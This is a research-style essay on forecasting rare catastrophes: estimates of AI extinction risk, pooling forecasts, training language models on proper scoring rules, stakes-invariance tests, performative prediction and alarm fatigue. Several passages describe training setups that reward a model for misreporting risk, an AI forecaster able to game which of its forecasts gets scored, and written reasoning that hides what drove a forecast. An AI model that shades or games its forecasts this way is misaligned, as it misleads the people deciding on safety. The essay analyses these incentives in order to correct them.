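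- A theory can supply one too. Astronomers can extrapolate from thousands of small asteroid impacts to large ones, but AI risk depends on technical progress and governance, for which no comparable model exists.
- That leaves personal judgement, and the judgements differ enormously. In the 2022 tournament, the middle half of AI experts' estimates of extinction by 2100 ran from 0.25% to 12%. A quarter of superforecasters gave figures at least 100 times lower than that 12%.

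Their argument is also about legitimacy. A government that restricts people's freedom owes them an explanation, and "forecasters said 3%" isn't one. They don't object to private firms or academics using the forecasts.

One reply is that governments can't avoid judging the probability, because a government that declines to act behaves as if it were below the threshold for action, whether or not it names a number. Disagreement among forecasters matters only if their estimates fall on both sides of that threshold. With R at 1,000, the lower quartile of the experts (0.25%) and the median superforecaster (0.38%) are both above the threshold of 0.1%, so a government could act without deciding who is right. With R at 49, the threshold is 2% and the decision depends on who is right. The objection is therefore strongest against burdensome policies, such as restrictions on openly released models (Narayanan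 and Kapoor's example), and weaker against light ones, such as requiring developers to report incidents.

This reply assumes that the truth is near the range of estimates. Narayanan and Kapoor could fairly answer that the range measures how much the participants disagree, and that the participants may share a bias. For instance, people who worry about AI are more likely to study it.

They also claim that you can't tell from track records who exaggerates small risks. They imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event, with those probabilities spread evenly between 0 and 100%. One always reports the true probability, and the other does the same but never goes below 1%. They calculate that each would have to make about a hundred million forecasts under log loss, or a trillion under the Brier score, for the better forecaster to have a 95% chance of scoring better.

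That result depends heavily on the design of the test. The two forecasters answer different questions, so luck with ordinary events outweighs the difference between them. If they answered the same questions, roughly 140,000 questions would be enough under log loss. If the grader kept only the questions on which the cautious forecaster said exactly 1%, about 1,400 would be enough. Larger exaggerations are even easier to catch. Someone who gives 1% to 300 independent one-in-a-million events will almost certainly see none of them happen, which would have a probability of only 5% if the forecasts were right. Scores can therefore detect exaggeration, but exaggeration about extinction is undetectable because nobody can assemble hundreds of comparable questions with known answers.

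Log loss is a proper score, so unsure forecasters do best to report the average of their range, weighted by how plausible each value is. Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that log loss pushes these forecasters towards the top of their range because it punishes underestimates so severely, but the average itself can be much nearer the top than most people would guess. If someone thinks a risk is equally likely to be one in a million or 1%, the average is about 0.5%. That is also the right number for the decision, because the expected harm from staying silent is proportional to it.

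The objection does show that no single estimate should be treated as a measurement. A policymaker who prefers 3% to 0.38%, or the reverse, has no track record to justify the choice. It is better to check whether a policy would be worthwhile across the whole range of forecasts, and to publish the reasons along with the numbers.

### Combining forecasts that disagree

A reader with several forecasts still needs one probability to compare with the threshold. Combining forecasts usually improves accuracy. In the 2022 tournament, the median forecast was more accurate than the typical individual's by about one standard deviation. But adding weak forecasters can reduce accuracy. In the Metaculus contest, a team of all 274 bots scored 12 points below the professionals, while the ten best bots nearly matched them.

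Tammet, Järv and Draheim (2026), in *Every pooling rule has its world*, show that the right way to combine two probabilities depends on how the sources are related. The stakes determine how much a wrong choice costs. Three of the rules are:

- **Average the probabilities** when the forecasters describe rival possibilities, only one of which is true. The weights are the chances that each possibility is the true one.
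- **Multiply the odds, then divide by the prior odds**, when the forecasters started from the same prior and saw independent evidence.
- **Average the log odds** when, for example, both started from even odds, saw independent evidence and reported twice the log odds that it justified.

For forecasts of 30% and 80% and a prior of 50%, the three rules give 55%, 63% and 57%. With that prior, their results always fall on the same side of 50%, so a test of accuracy at a 50% threshold can't distinguish them. They lead to different decisions at other thresholds. In simulations with independent evidence and a 20% threshold, averaging the probabilities led to about 10% more loss than the correct rule.

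The differences can be much larger for rare dangers. Suppose one forecaster says 0.005%, another says 1%, and the prior was 0.1%.

| Rule | Combined probability | Decision at R = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Average the probabilities | 0.50% | Alarm |
| Average the log odds | 0.07% | Silence |
| Multiply the odds, correct for the prior | 0.05% | Silence |

With R at 1, every rule recommends silence and the choice doesn't matter.

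Forgetting to correct for the prior is especially dangerous. If two forecasters both say 0.1%, multiplying their odds without the correction gives about one in a million, far lower than either of them believes. With a prior of 0.1%, the corrected answer is still 0.1%. Organisers of forecasting tournaments sometimes push the combined forecast further from 50% because this has improved scores on ordinary questions. For a rare danger, that pushes the probability towards zero and can produce the same false reassurance.

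Readers often don't know how their sources are related. In that case, they can average the answers from the different rules, weighting each by how plausible the relationship it assumes is. In the example above, suppose there is an 11% chance that the forecasters hold rival views of the world, either of which could be right, and that otherwise they saw independent evidence. The combined probability is then just over 0.1%, so a reader with R at 1,000 should raise the alarm.

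## Training language models to forecast risk

A proper score can train a forecaster as well as grade one. In reinforcement learning, a model produces many outputs, and training makes the ones that earn higher rewards more likely. If the outputs are forecasts, the score can be the reward. Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026), in *Future-as-Label*, use news that is already old, so that nobody has to wait for the outcomes:

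1. Choose a past date and collect only the news published up to then.
2. Use that news to write a yes-or-no question about something that happened, or failed to happen, later.
3. Give the model the question and the news, and let it reason and state a probability. Repeat this to get several forecasts for the same question (the team used four).
4. Have a second model find out what happened. It can read later news but never sees the forecasts. Discard the question if the answer is unclear.
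5. Give each forecast its logarithmic score, which is log loss with the sign reversed, so that higher is better.
6. Subtract the question's average reward, then adjust the model so that the reasoning behind above-average forecasts becomes more likely.

Suppose the model gives four forecasts for an event whose true probability is 10%.

| Forecast | Reward minus average if the event happens | If it does not | Expected value |
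|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | −1.04 | +0.17 | +0.05 |
| 10% | −0.35 | +0.12 | +0.07 |
| 20% | +0.35 | 0.00 | +0.03 |
| 40% | +1.04 | −0.29 | −0.16 |

After any single outcome, training pushes the model hardest towards a wrong forecast, which is 40% if the event happens and 5% if it doesn't. The honest forecast of 10% gains the most only over many similar questions.

The team trained Qwen3-32B, an open model, on 5,120 questions. On 293 questions from Metaculus, its Brier score improved from 0.247 to 0.179, while a model seven times larger without this training scored 0.211. Before training, Qwen3-32B did little better than always answering 50%, which would score 0.25.

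Training on old news can leak outcomes to the model. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (Xu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two kinds of leak: the evidence may include information from after the forecast date, or the model may have read about the outcome during its original training. *ALPHABET* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) guards against the second kind by training only on events that took place after the model's public release. *FutureWorld* (Han, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) avoids both by having models forecast events that haven't happened yet. The system collects forecasts at eight in the evening, looks up the outcomes a day later and then updates the model. Three open models improved over successive rounds, but only on events that resolve within a day.

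Ye and colleagues also let the model search for its own evidence and had it forecast each event on several dates. Training lowered its Brier score from 0.731 to 0.626, using a version of the score for multiple outcomes that runs from 0 (best) to 2. Most of the gain came from judging evidence better. Given the same articles, the trained model scored about 0.06 better than the original. Using the articles the trained model found, instead of those the original found, improved the score by only 0.01 to 0.02.

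### Five rewards for the same model

*How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*, by Turtel and colleagues with the forecasting researchers Ville Satopää and Philip Tetlock, examines whether the choice of proper score matters in training. The team trained five versions of GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, on the same 7,076 questions about news events, using a different reward for each version. They then tested each version on 965 other questions, with five forecasts per question.

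Besides the Brier and logarithmic scores, they used the spherical score and two beta scores. The spherical score divides the probability given to the actual outcome by √(*p*² + (1 − *p*)²). Beta(8,8) puts most of its weight near 50%, while Beta(2,8) is asymmetric, with its weight centred on 20%.

| Reward | Brier score | Log loss | Expected calibration error | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logarithmic | 0.1653 | 0.513 | 0.043 | 0.741 |
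| Brier | 0.1648 | 0.519 | 0.057 | 0.751 |
| Spherical | 0.1680 | 0.527 | 0.054 | 0.735 |
| Beta(2,8) | 0.1677 | 0.522 | 0.045 | 0.737 |
| Beta(8,8) | 0.1731 | 0.554 | 0.095 | 0.737 |
| None (untrained) | 0.1861 | 0.559 | 0.110 | 0.725 |

Training clearly improved the forecasts, with the Brier reward lowering the Brier score by 0.021 (95% confidence interval 0.012 to 0.031). The choice of reward mattered much less, and the ranking in the table is uncertain. When the team repeated the training three times with each of the two leading rewards, the Brier-trained models scored from 0.1635 to 0.1682, a wider range than the gap between the best four rewards. The log-trained models did slightly better on average, scoring 0.1651 against 0.1662 for the Brier-trained models. Beta(2,8) ranked first on both Brier score and calibration when the team counted only one forecast per question.

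Models did not reliably do best on the score they were trained on. The log-trained model came first on Beta(2,8) and the model trained on Beta(2,8) came third, although that order also reversed with one forecast per question. The model trained on Beta(8,8) was the worst of the five on that score. This fits Autor and colleagues' finding with X-rays that training on a weighted loss was not the best way to reduce that loss.

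The rewards differed more clearly in the kinds of error that remained after training. The team used a statistical model to split each improvement into parts due to bias, information and noise. Bias is a tendency to forecast too high or too low overall. Information is the variation in forecasts that tracks what happens, and noise is the variation that doesn't. The figures are percentages of the untrained model's Brier score, and a negative number means training made that part worse.

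| Reward | Gain from less bias | Gain from more information | Gain from less noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logarithmic | 6.1 | 1.3 | 2.6 |
| Brier | 5.8 | 3.7 | 0.4 |
| Spherical | 6.4 | 2.2 | −0.4 |
| Beta(2,8) | 6.6 | 1.9 | 0.4 |
| Beta(8,8) | 3.7 | 3.7 | −1.6 |

The contrast between the first two rows persisted across the three repeated runs. It matters because a developer can reduce noise by averaging several forecasts and correct a consistent bias by recalibrating, but can't add information that the forecasts lack. Someone who can query the model many times may therefore prefer the Brier reward, while someone who acts on a single forecast may prefer the logarithmic one.

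The experiment covers one model and one dataset. Three of the five rewards had one training run each, and all five used the same settings, which may have suited some rewards better than others. The model trained with the Beta(8,8) reward gave answers about seven times as long as the one trained with the spherical reward, and its forecasts were worse.

### Why this doesn't settle the case of very costly misses

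About 27% of the training questions resolved "yes", but a reader who considers false reassurance 1,000 times as bad as a false alarm (R = 1,000) needs a model that can tell a 0.05% risk from a 0.5% risk.

The team's 0.1% floor on forecasts is also just above the alarm threshold at R = 1,000, so every forecast from a model held to it would trigger an alarm. The forecasts would be useless to this reader, however good the model's Brier score.

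Learning about rare events is harder than lowering the floor. Suppose the true risk is 0.5% and the model's sampled forecasts are 0.05% and 0.5%. If the event doesn't happen, the lower forecast earns 0.0045 more logarithmic reward. If it does, the higher one earns 2.3 more. On average, the 0.5% forecast earns 0.007 more. But in 100 independent questions of this kind, there is a 61% chance that no event happens, and then every update pushes the model towards false reassurance. A training set of 7,076 such questions would contain only about 35 events.

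The Brier reward is even weaker, since the honest forecast's expected lead is only 0.00002. For rare dangers, the logarithmic score or a score that puts its weight on low thresholds is the better starting point. However, nobody has yet run the five-reward experiment on thousands of unlikely events and measured decision loss at low thresholds.

### Training details that undo honesty

A proper score rewards honest forecasts only if the training algorithm preserves its incentives. GRPO, a popular algorithm for training models to reason, subtracts the group's average reward from each reward, then divides by the standard deviation of rewards within the group. In the example of four forecasts, the standard deviation is 0.77 if the event happens and 0.18 if it doesn't, so the division gives much less weight to rewards when the event happens. The expected update then favors the 5% forecast over the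 true 10%, and the model learns as if the risk were about 2.5%.

When a model's forecasts cluster closely around the true probability *p*, a small change in the forecast moves the logarithmic reward in proportion to 1/*p* if the event happens and 1/(1 − *p*) if it doesn't. The spread of rewards is therefore (1 − *p*)/*p* times larger when the event happens, and dividing the rewards by their spread roughly squares the forecast odds. A 1% risk has odds of 1 to 99, which become 1 to 9,801, or about 0.01%. For a reader with R at 1,000, the 1% forecast would warrant an alarm, but the 0.01% forecast wouldn't. The same ratio holds for every smooth proper score, so switching to another one doesn't help.

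In *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, Bereket and Leskovec (2025) ran a simulation with known probabilities and found that dividing by the spread pushed every forecast to 1% or 99%, the lowest and highest values allowed, depending on whether the true probability was below or above 50%. When they trained a language model to predict the results of gene experiments, its expected calibration error was 0.292 with the division and 0.036 without it, while accuracy was almost the same (67% and 68%). Ye and colleagues found the same pattern with news events. They also proved that with more than two outcomes, the distortion can flatten forecasts instead of sharpening them. The remedy is to subtract the average without dividing by the spread, as Turtel and colleagues did.

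A badly placed floor does similar damage. Clipping the forecast keeps the score proper, but some developers clip only the penalty. A forecast of zero then gets the same penalty as a forecast of 0.1% if the event happens, and still earns a perfect score if it doesn't. Ye and colleagues show that when the true risk is below the floor, reporting zero scores better on average than reporting the true risk. The problem extends above the floor, up to a risk of about 0.27%. A reader with R at 1,000 should raise the alarm when the risk is 0.2%, but this reward trains the model to forecast zero.

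Many developers add a penalty for departing from the original model, to keep the trained model from drifting into strange behaviour. With a penalty of strength β, the best policy multiplies the original model's probability of giving each answer by exp(expected reward/β), then rescales. When the true risk is 0.5% and β = 0.001, the value Bereket and Leskovec used, training on the logarithmic score multiplies the odds of answering 0.5% rather than 0.05% by about 1,100. Training on the Brier score multiplies them by 1.02, so a model that usually answered 0.05% would continue to do so. Bereket and Leskovec still got calibrated forecasts with this penalty, but their model could only answer between 1% and 99%.

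The last addition is a reward for being right. Developers who train models on mathematics usually give 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, which gives the model no reason to report doubt. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, have the model state an answer and its confidence in it, and subtract the squared error of that confidence from the reward for correctness. They call the method RLCR. If an answer has a probability *p* of being right, an honest report of *p* earns on average

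*p* − *p*(1 − *p*) = *p*²

The expected reward rises with *p*, the probability that the answer is correct, so the model does best to give its most probable answer and state its confidence honestly. On questions that require combining facts from several texts, expected calibration error was 0.03 with this method and 0.37 with rewards for correctness alone. Accuracy was almost the same, at 62.1% and 63.0% respectively.

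Damani and colleagues prove that this works for bounded scores and can fail for the logarithmic score. Under the logarithmic score, a model that gives an answer it knows is wrong and states zero confidence scores 0. If it instead gives an answer with a 50% chance of being right and states 50% confidence, it scores 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19 on average. The deliberately wrong answer scores higher until the chance of being right reaches about 65%.

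In risk forecasting, the correctness reward has a different fault. If the model must answer "danger" or "no danger", the answer most likely to be correct for a 5% risk is "no danger". A developer who treats that answer as the verdict has weighted false reassurance and false alarm equally (R = 1). If the grader instead derives the answer from the forecast, counting anything above 50% as "danger", the correctness reward is just a decision loss at the 50% threshold. The total reward is still proper, but it puts extra weight on a threshold that no one worried about catastrophe would use.

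### Should the forecasting model know the costs?

A proper score doesn't require the forecaster to know R, and there are good reasons to withhold it. One forecast can then serve readers who weigh misses and false alarms differently. Also, a model given R may raise its forecast to be safe when a miss would be terrible, which could count the harm of a miss twice.

Yamin, Fernandes and colleagues (2026) found in *Training Language Models to Be Coherent Decision-Makers* that small models change their forecasts when told the costs of each error. They gave six models, with 2 to 12 billion parameters, 200 cases from fields such as medicine and finance. They first asked for a probability from the evidence alone. In a fresh conversation, they gave the same evidence, added the costs of each error, and asked for both a probability and an action. When the models answered without written reasoning, mentioning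 the costs moved their probabilities by 16 to 24 percentage points on average, after adjusting for random variation between samples. Between a quarter and a half of their actions also contradicted the probability in the same answer.

That second failure is the main argument for training decisions directly. A good forecast is useless if the system then acts against it, and in practice the stakes are often described in prose rather than given as a value of R. Knowing the stakes also helps a model that searches for its own evidence, because an article that could separate a 0.05% risk from a 0.5% risk is worth finding at R = 1,000 but not at R = 1.

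Yamin and colleagues trained the models to repeat the probability they had given before seeing any costs, and to take the action with the lowest expected cost at that probability. Training reduced the shift in probabilities after the models saw the costs to between 2 and 12 points. When they reasoned in writing, three of the models chose the wrong action in under 2% of cases where the costs were described in a way they had seen in training. But when the training had left out a whole type of description, such as bets or insurance, the models that answered without reasoning still chose wrongly in 16% to 43% of cases, because they had partly learned the wording of the descriptions instead of the rule for choosing an action.

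Their largest cost ratio was 10 to 1, so the results may not carry over to severe risks. A shift of 2 percentage points hardly matters at that ratio's threshold of 9%, but it is 20 times the threshold of 0.1% at R = 1,000.

Using decision loss alone as the reward can also leave the model with nothing to learn from a question. If all eight sampled forecasts are above the 0.1% threshold, they lead to the same action and earn the same reward. A score spread over a range of thresholds avoids this.

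The case for separation seems stronger the simpler the decision is. Comparing a probability with 1/(1 + R) takes one line of ordinary code, which always applies the threshold consistently. A language model is useful for extracting the costs from a document and noticing when one is missing. Yamin and colleagues tested this too. For five of their six models, they got the best overall results when one trained model checked whether the costs were complete and another made the decision. The model that gathers evidence can be told that differences between 0.01% and 1% matter without being told which error is worse.

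### A stakes-invariance test

If a forecasting model may see the costs, a developer should check that they change its recommendation and not its probability. The test could run as follows:

1. Collect cases whose risks range from about 0.01% to 10%, and let the model answer in fractions of a percent.
2. Ask for the probability alone, with no mention of stakes, about 20 times per case.
3. In fresh conversations, give the same evidence with R set to 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and 10,000, again about 20 times each, and ask for a probability and an action.
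4. Plot the logarithm of the stated odds against the logarithm of R. A flat line means that the stakes leave the forecast alone. A slope of 1 means that the model multiplies its odds by R, as the multiplied penalty for misses teaches forecasters to do.
5. Check that the action changes where the probability crosses 1/(1 + R).

Here is how three invented models might answer when the evidence supports a risk of 0.5%:

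| R | Alarm threshold | Coherent model | Model that inflates its forecast | Model that ignores the stakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 0.5%, silence | 0.5%, silence | 0.5%, silence |
| 100 | 0.99% | 0.5%, silence | 33%, alarm | 0.5%, silence |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 0.5%, alarm | 83%, alarm | 0.5%, silence |

At R = 1,000, the second model makes the right recommendation for the wrong reason, and only its probability reveals the error. At R = 100, the same error causes a false alarm. The third model passes the check on probabilities but would miss the danger.

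Log odds suit this test better than percentage points, because a tenfold change from 0.05% to 0.5% is only 0.45 percentage points. If repeated answers to the same prompt typically differ by a factor of two, 20 samples at each value of R are enough to detect a doubling of the odds in a single case.

Developers should also vary the wording of the costs. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) presents the same decision as a target threshold, as a pair of error costs and as a bet, then estimates the probability at which the model is equally likely to act or hold back. Developers can compare that estimate with the correct threshold for each wording. They should keep some wordings out of training so they can test whether the model has merely memorised the format.

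Asking a model whether the stakes influenced its forecast, or reading its reasoning, is not a reliable way to find out. In *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026) removed articles from the evidence given to a model trained for forecasting. In 23% of the cases where removing articles had a large effect, the forecast changed but the written reasoning did not.

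The stakes can sometimes be evidence of how likely an event is. If a developer is said to have spent heavily on guarding against an attack, a sensible forecaster might conclude that the attack is more likely. The tester should therefore assign the stakes at random and tell the model so, which leaves it no good reason to change its forecast when the stakes change.

A model can pass this or other consistency checks and still be wrong about the risk, so the developer should include cases with known outcomes and report log loss alongside the slope.

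## What warnings do to outcomes, trust and forecasters

The scores discussed so far assume that a forecast does not affect the outcome, that people keep responding to alarms, and that forecasters care only about their scores. All three assumptions can fail once people act on warnings.

### Prevented disasters look like false alarms

Suppose a forecaster assesses 20,000 deployments of AI systems. Without precautions, half would have a 1% risk of disaster and half a 0.05% risk, and the forecaster reports exactly those figures. With R at 1,000, the developer takes precautions only in the first half, where they prevent 95% of the disasters.

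| Forecast | Deployments | Precautions | Disasters if nobody had acted | Disasters on record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10,000 | Yes | 100 | 5 |
| 0.05% | 10,000 | No | 5 | 5 |

A grader who sees only the last column finds the same disaster rate in both groups, so the 1% forecasts look twenty times too high and AUC is 0.50 instead of 0.73. The decision loss is even more misleading because it makes never warning look better than warning. The grader counts 9,995 false alarms and five misses, for a loss of 14,995, while never warning appears to give a loss of only 10,000 (ten disasters at 1,000 each). Without the warnings there would have been 105 disasters, for a loss of 105,000.

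A more effective response to a warning makes the forecaster look less accurate. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) calls a model affected in this way a "victim of its own success". In its example, a model warns of dangerously low blood pressure in patients with sepsis. Doctors give fluids and hydrocortisone, the patient's blood pressure holds up, and the model seems to have overestimated the risk.

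Disasters can still follow warnings that are ignored. If the developer had ignored a random 2,000 of its 10,000 warnings, about 20 disasters would have followed those warnings and four would have followed the other 8,000. Most of the forecaster's recorded hits would then come from warnings that did no good.

Retraining on such a record can be dangerous. The new model puts the first group's risk at 0.05%, below the alarm threshold, so the developer drops the precautions and about 100 disasters follow. Retraining on those disasters restores the 1% forecast, and the cycle starts again. Liley, Emerson and colleagues (2020) prove in *Model updating after interventions paradoxically introduces bias* that repeated retraining can settle into an oscillation like this when people respond strongly to the forecasts. In their simplest illustration, widespread vaccination makes influenza look like a small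 risk, and a naive update then suggests that vaccination is unnecessary.

### When no announced forecast can be right

*Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) calls the influence of predictions on the outcomes they predict "performativity". In the example, no announced forecast for the first group can be correct, because announcing a figure above the alarm threshold lowers the risk to 0.05%, while announcing one below it leaves the risk at 1%.

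The economist Oskar Morgenstern argued in 1928 that economic forecasting was impossible because people react to a published forecast and change the outcome. In 1954 Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, showed that if the outcome changes continuously with the forecast, at least one forecast will still come true after it is published.

A forecast that is accurate once people have responded to it may still be a bad one to publish. Suppose the risk without precautions is 1%, and the developer takes more precautions when the forecast is higher, preventing 70% of disasters at a forecast of 0.3% and 95% at a forecast of 1%. A forecast of 0.3% would be accurate, because the precautions would reduce the risk to 0.3%. But it would lead to 30 disasters per 10,000 cases, compared with five for a forecast of 1%. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*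 (2025) makes the general point that such calibrated forecasts are always achievable but not always desirable.

Good scores after deployment can be a bad sign. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) shows that a model calibrated both before and after deployment is useless for decisions, because it can't have changed any outcomes. The paper also shows what a fall in AUC means when there are two risk groups and the new policy protects only the high-risk one. The fall means that the policy helped if nobody had protection before, but if everyone had it, the fall means that the low-risk group has suffered from losing it.

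### Forecasting the risk if nobody responds

The most direct remedy is to ask instead how likely the disaster is if nobody responds. *Prediction meets causal inference* calls this the "hypothetical" strategy and illustrates it with a couple's chance of natural pregnancy without IVF. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) shows that a forecast for each possible response has a fixed target if the forecast affects the outcome only through the response. In the AI example, the forecaster would report 1% without precautions and 0.05% with them. The developer can also use the two figures to calculate what share of the harm the precautions prevent, which it needs to set the threshold.

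However, only one of the two forecasts can be checked against an outcome, and the forecaster can influence which one. For a deployment in the second group, the risk without precautions is 0.05%, and an honest forecaster expects a log loss of 0.0043. If the forecaster instead reports 1% for "no precautions", the developer takes precautions and the risk falls to 0.0025%. Only the "with precautions" forecast is then scored. If it is honest, its expected log loss is only 0.0003, and the false 1% is never tested. Boeken and colleagues prove that ordinary proper scores fail in this way even when each conditional forecast has a fixed target. One of their solutions is to base the score partly on the decision-maker's results. The needless alarm would then count against the forecaster, because it costs about 1 while silence has an expected cost of 0.5.

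The same incentive could affect an AI trained to forecast. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) describes a newspaper's AI that predicts whether a bank will suffer a run. Because readers react to the forecast, 10%, 60% and 90% would each be the correct probability if published. Forecasts of 10% and 90% have the same expected Brier score, 0.09, so the score gives the AI no reason to prefer 10%, which makes a run much less likely. In the paper's simulations, the best-scoring reports were often wrong by more than 5–10%. Training on old news avoids this incentive, since a forecast can't affect something that has already happened, but the outcomes still reflect how people responded to earlier warnings.

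Another remedy is to score an intermediate outcome that the response to a warning doesn't change. If police act on a referral and find weapons and a written plan, the alarm was right even though nobody was hurt. An outside re-test can show that a model has a dangerous capability whether or not safeguards have prevented its misuse. *Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets* (2023) recommends observable proxies because they separate the forecaster's score from the decision. The proxy must still track the danger, and a search that finds nothing doesn't show there was no plan.

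A grader can also limit scoring to the cases where nobody acted, but those are rarely a fair sample. Suppose a forecaster gives each of 10,000 deployments a 1% risk, which is right on average because half have a true risk of 1.8% and half 0.2%. If the developer can tell the two groups apart and protects the riskier one, the rest will show a rate of 0.2%, and a calibrated forecaster will seem to have overstated the risk fivefold. *Prediction Under Interventions* offers measures that use ordinary records to estimate how well forecasts would perform under a chosen response. Balcarcel and colleagues warn that such methods depend on strong assumptions about unrecorded reasons for acting.

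Liley and colleagues suggest solving that problem with a randomly selected "hold-out" set of cases in which nobody acts on the forecast. That may be reasonable for spam, but if the risk of disaster is 1% per deployment, observing about ten disasters would mean leaving 1,000 deployments unprotected and letting those disasters happen. For severe harms, it is better to measure intermediate outcomes.

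### Do false alarms make people stop listening?

About three-quarters of tornado warnings in the United States are false alarms, so researchers have looked there for a "cry wolf" effect. The most worrying result comes from *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (Simmons and Sutter, 2009), which analyses tornadoes from 1986 to 2004. Where the false-alarm ratio, the share of warnings that prove false, was one standard deviation higher, tornadoes killed 12–29% more people and injured 14–32% more, other things being equal. The study has no data on whether anyone ignored a warning.

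For *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect*, Trainor, Nagele and colleagues surveyed 804 residents of counties that had tornado warnings between 2008 and 2010, asking them within a month of a warning what they had done. County false-alarm ratios ten percentage points higher were associated with about 18% lower odds of taking any protective action, and about 39% lower odds of sheltering instead of doing nothing. But a county's actual ratio didn't predict how common residents thought false alarms were, and nearly two-thirds thought they were very rare. It seems unlikely that people would lose trust because of false alarms they hadn't noticed, so some other difference between counties may explain the result, and Trainor and colleagues themselves urge caution.

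In four online surveys of 4,162 people in the southeastern states in 2016, Lim, Liu and Egnoto's *Cry Wolf Effect* found that neither the actual false-alarm ratio nor the number of warnings predicted protective action. People who believed false alarms were common were more likely to act. This is weaker evidence against an effect than the sample size suggests, because the false-alarm ratio had limited variation. It averaged about 87%, and some 30% of participants lived in counties where every warning had been false.

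The results of an experiment by Jared LeClerc and Susan Joslyn at the University of Washington are also mixed. PreventionWeb calls it the first evidence that false alarms contribute to people ignoring weather warnings, but Lim and colleagues cite it as finding that fewer false alarms did not significantly improve compliance. Both could be true if the effect is small. The more useful finding is that people trusted and followed warnings more when these included a probability, as reported in Insurance Journal's *How ‘Crying Wolf’ in Bad Weather Warnings Erodes Public Compliance* (2015).

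Hospitals have far more alarms. *Improving the Safety, Effectiveness, and Efficiency of Clinical Alarm Systems* cites research in which 86–99.5% of alarms from patient monitors were false, and nurses in intensive care faced 150–400 alarms per patient per day. Some nurses ignored alarms or turned them off. *Alarm-Related Workload in Default and Modified Alarm Settings* notes that the US Food and Drug Administration has reported 566 alarm-related deaths, but it is unclear from that figure how many resulted from a loss of trust. Heavy alarm loads don't always lead to neglect. *The heuristics of nurse responsiveness to critical patient monitor and ventilator alarms* describes an earlier study of a neonatal unit that counted "repeat" alarms, which sound when a problem has lasted 45 seconds and no nurse has responded. These were infrequent enough that the researchers judged safe monitoring feasible.

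A nurse with 400 alarms a day may miss a real one for lack of time, even if she trusts the monitor. Staff who review flags for misuse are more like that nurse than like householders in tornado country who have stopped believing warnings. Hiring more reviewers would reduce overload, but it would not restore the public's trust in warnings.

### Putting lost trust into the threshold

Suppose people heed a warning with probability *h*, and heeding a correct one avoids a loss of R. Each false alarm lowers the chance that they heed each of the next *N* warnings by *d*, and a share *s* of those warnings are correct. A false alarm then costs 1 directly and *dNs*R through lost trust. The expected benefit of warning about a real danger is *h*R, so the threshold becomes

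*t* = (1 + *dNs*R) / (1 + *dNs*R + *h*R)

Take R = 1,000, *h* = 90% and *s* = 10%:

| Effect of one false alarm on heeding | Full cost of a false alarm | Alarm threshold |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 0.11% |
| One percentage point lower for the next warning | 2 | 0.22% |
| One percentage point lower for each of the next 20 warnings | 21 | 2.3% |

How long the distrust lasts therefore matters as much as how strong it is, but the tornado studies provide little evidence about duration. Lim and colleagues note that missed events can damage trust too. If a miss damaged trust as much as a false alarm does, the last threshold would fall only from 2.3% to 2.2%, because the loss from a miss is already so large. Raising the threshold also increases *s*, so the developer should recalculate both until they are consistent.

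When trust is at stake, the threshold no longer falls to zero as R grows. In the last row it never goes below about 2.2%, because people who distrust warnings lose protection against later dangers that are just as severe. This limits the argument for constant alarm about enormous harms, but only if there will be later dangers of similar size. The limit doesn't apply to a catastrophe that can happen only once, or to safeguards that a developer can add without anyone else having to heed a warning.

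### When forecasters have something else at stake

A proper score makes honesty a forecaster's best strategy only if the forecaster has no other stake in how the forecast is used. *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts* (Boutilier, 2011) gives the example of a mayor who will move a ceremony from the park to a banquet hall if rain is likely. A weather forecaster with ties to the hall's owner has a reason to exaggerate the chance of rain.

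When a danger is rare, even a small outside incentive can outweigh the scoring penalty for understating it. Suppose an evaluator earns $10,000 minus $10,000 times the Brier score, plus a $5,000 bonus if a product launches. The developer will launch if the reported risk is below 0.1%. An evaluator who believes the risk is 1% can report just under 0.1% and lose, on average, 81 cents of the score-based payment. Log loss at the same rate would raise that average loss to about $141, still far less than the bonus.

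Fear of blame has the opposite effect and pushes forecasts up. Suppose another evaluator believes the risk is 0.05% but would lose $100,000 if a disaster happened after their forecast raised no alarm. Reporting just over 0.1%, which raises the alarm, avoids an expected loss of $50 and costs a quarter of a cent in Brier score.

Boutilier's remedy is to cancel the outside interest by paying the evaluator the same $5,000 if the launch doesn't happen, so that only the score influences the report. This requires knowing what the evaluator stands to gain, and nobody can put an exact figure on a promotion or a colleague's goodwill. Boutilier shows that when the interest is only roughly known, a score can still limit the damage if it penalises errors sharply near the point where the decision changes. This is another reason to put threshold weight around the alarm threshold.

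### Contests that pay only the winner

Prizes for the top places distort forecasts even when nobody cares about the decision. *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms* (Sempere and Lawsen, 2021) simulates a five-question contest in which a forecaster who knows the true distributions competes against 30 others. This forecaster finishes in the top three 13.5% of the time with honest forecasts, 16.2% after distorting one forecast, and 17.3% after distorting two. The incentive to distort a single forecast is much weaker once a contest has about ten questions.

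Ten questions are far too few for a prize to reward honest forecasts of rare events. Suppose 100 people each forecast ten independent disasters with a true risk of 1%, and 99 of them honestly say 1%. If the last person says 0.5% every time, they win whenever no disaster happens, which is 90% of the time. Honestly saying 1% would have given them about a 1% chance of the prize. Once many people have copied this, someone who says 2% can win whenever a disaster does happen. The prize therefore encourages people to understate the risk at first and exaggerate it later, rather than report it accurately.

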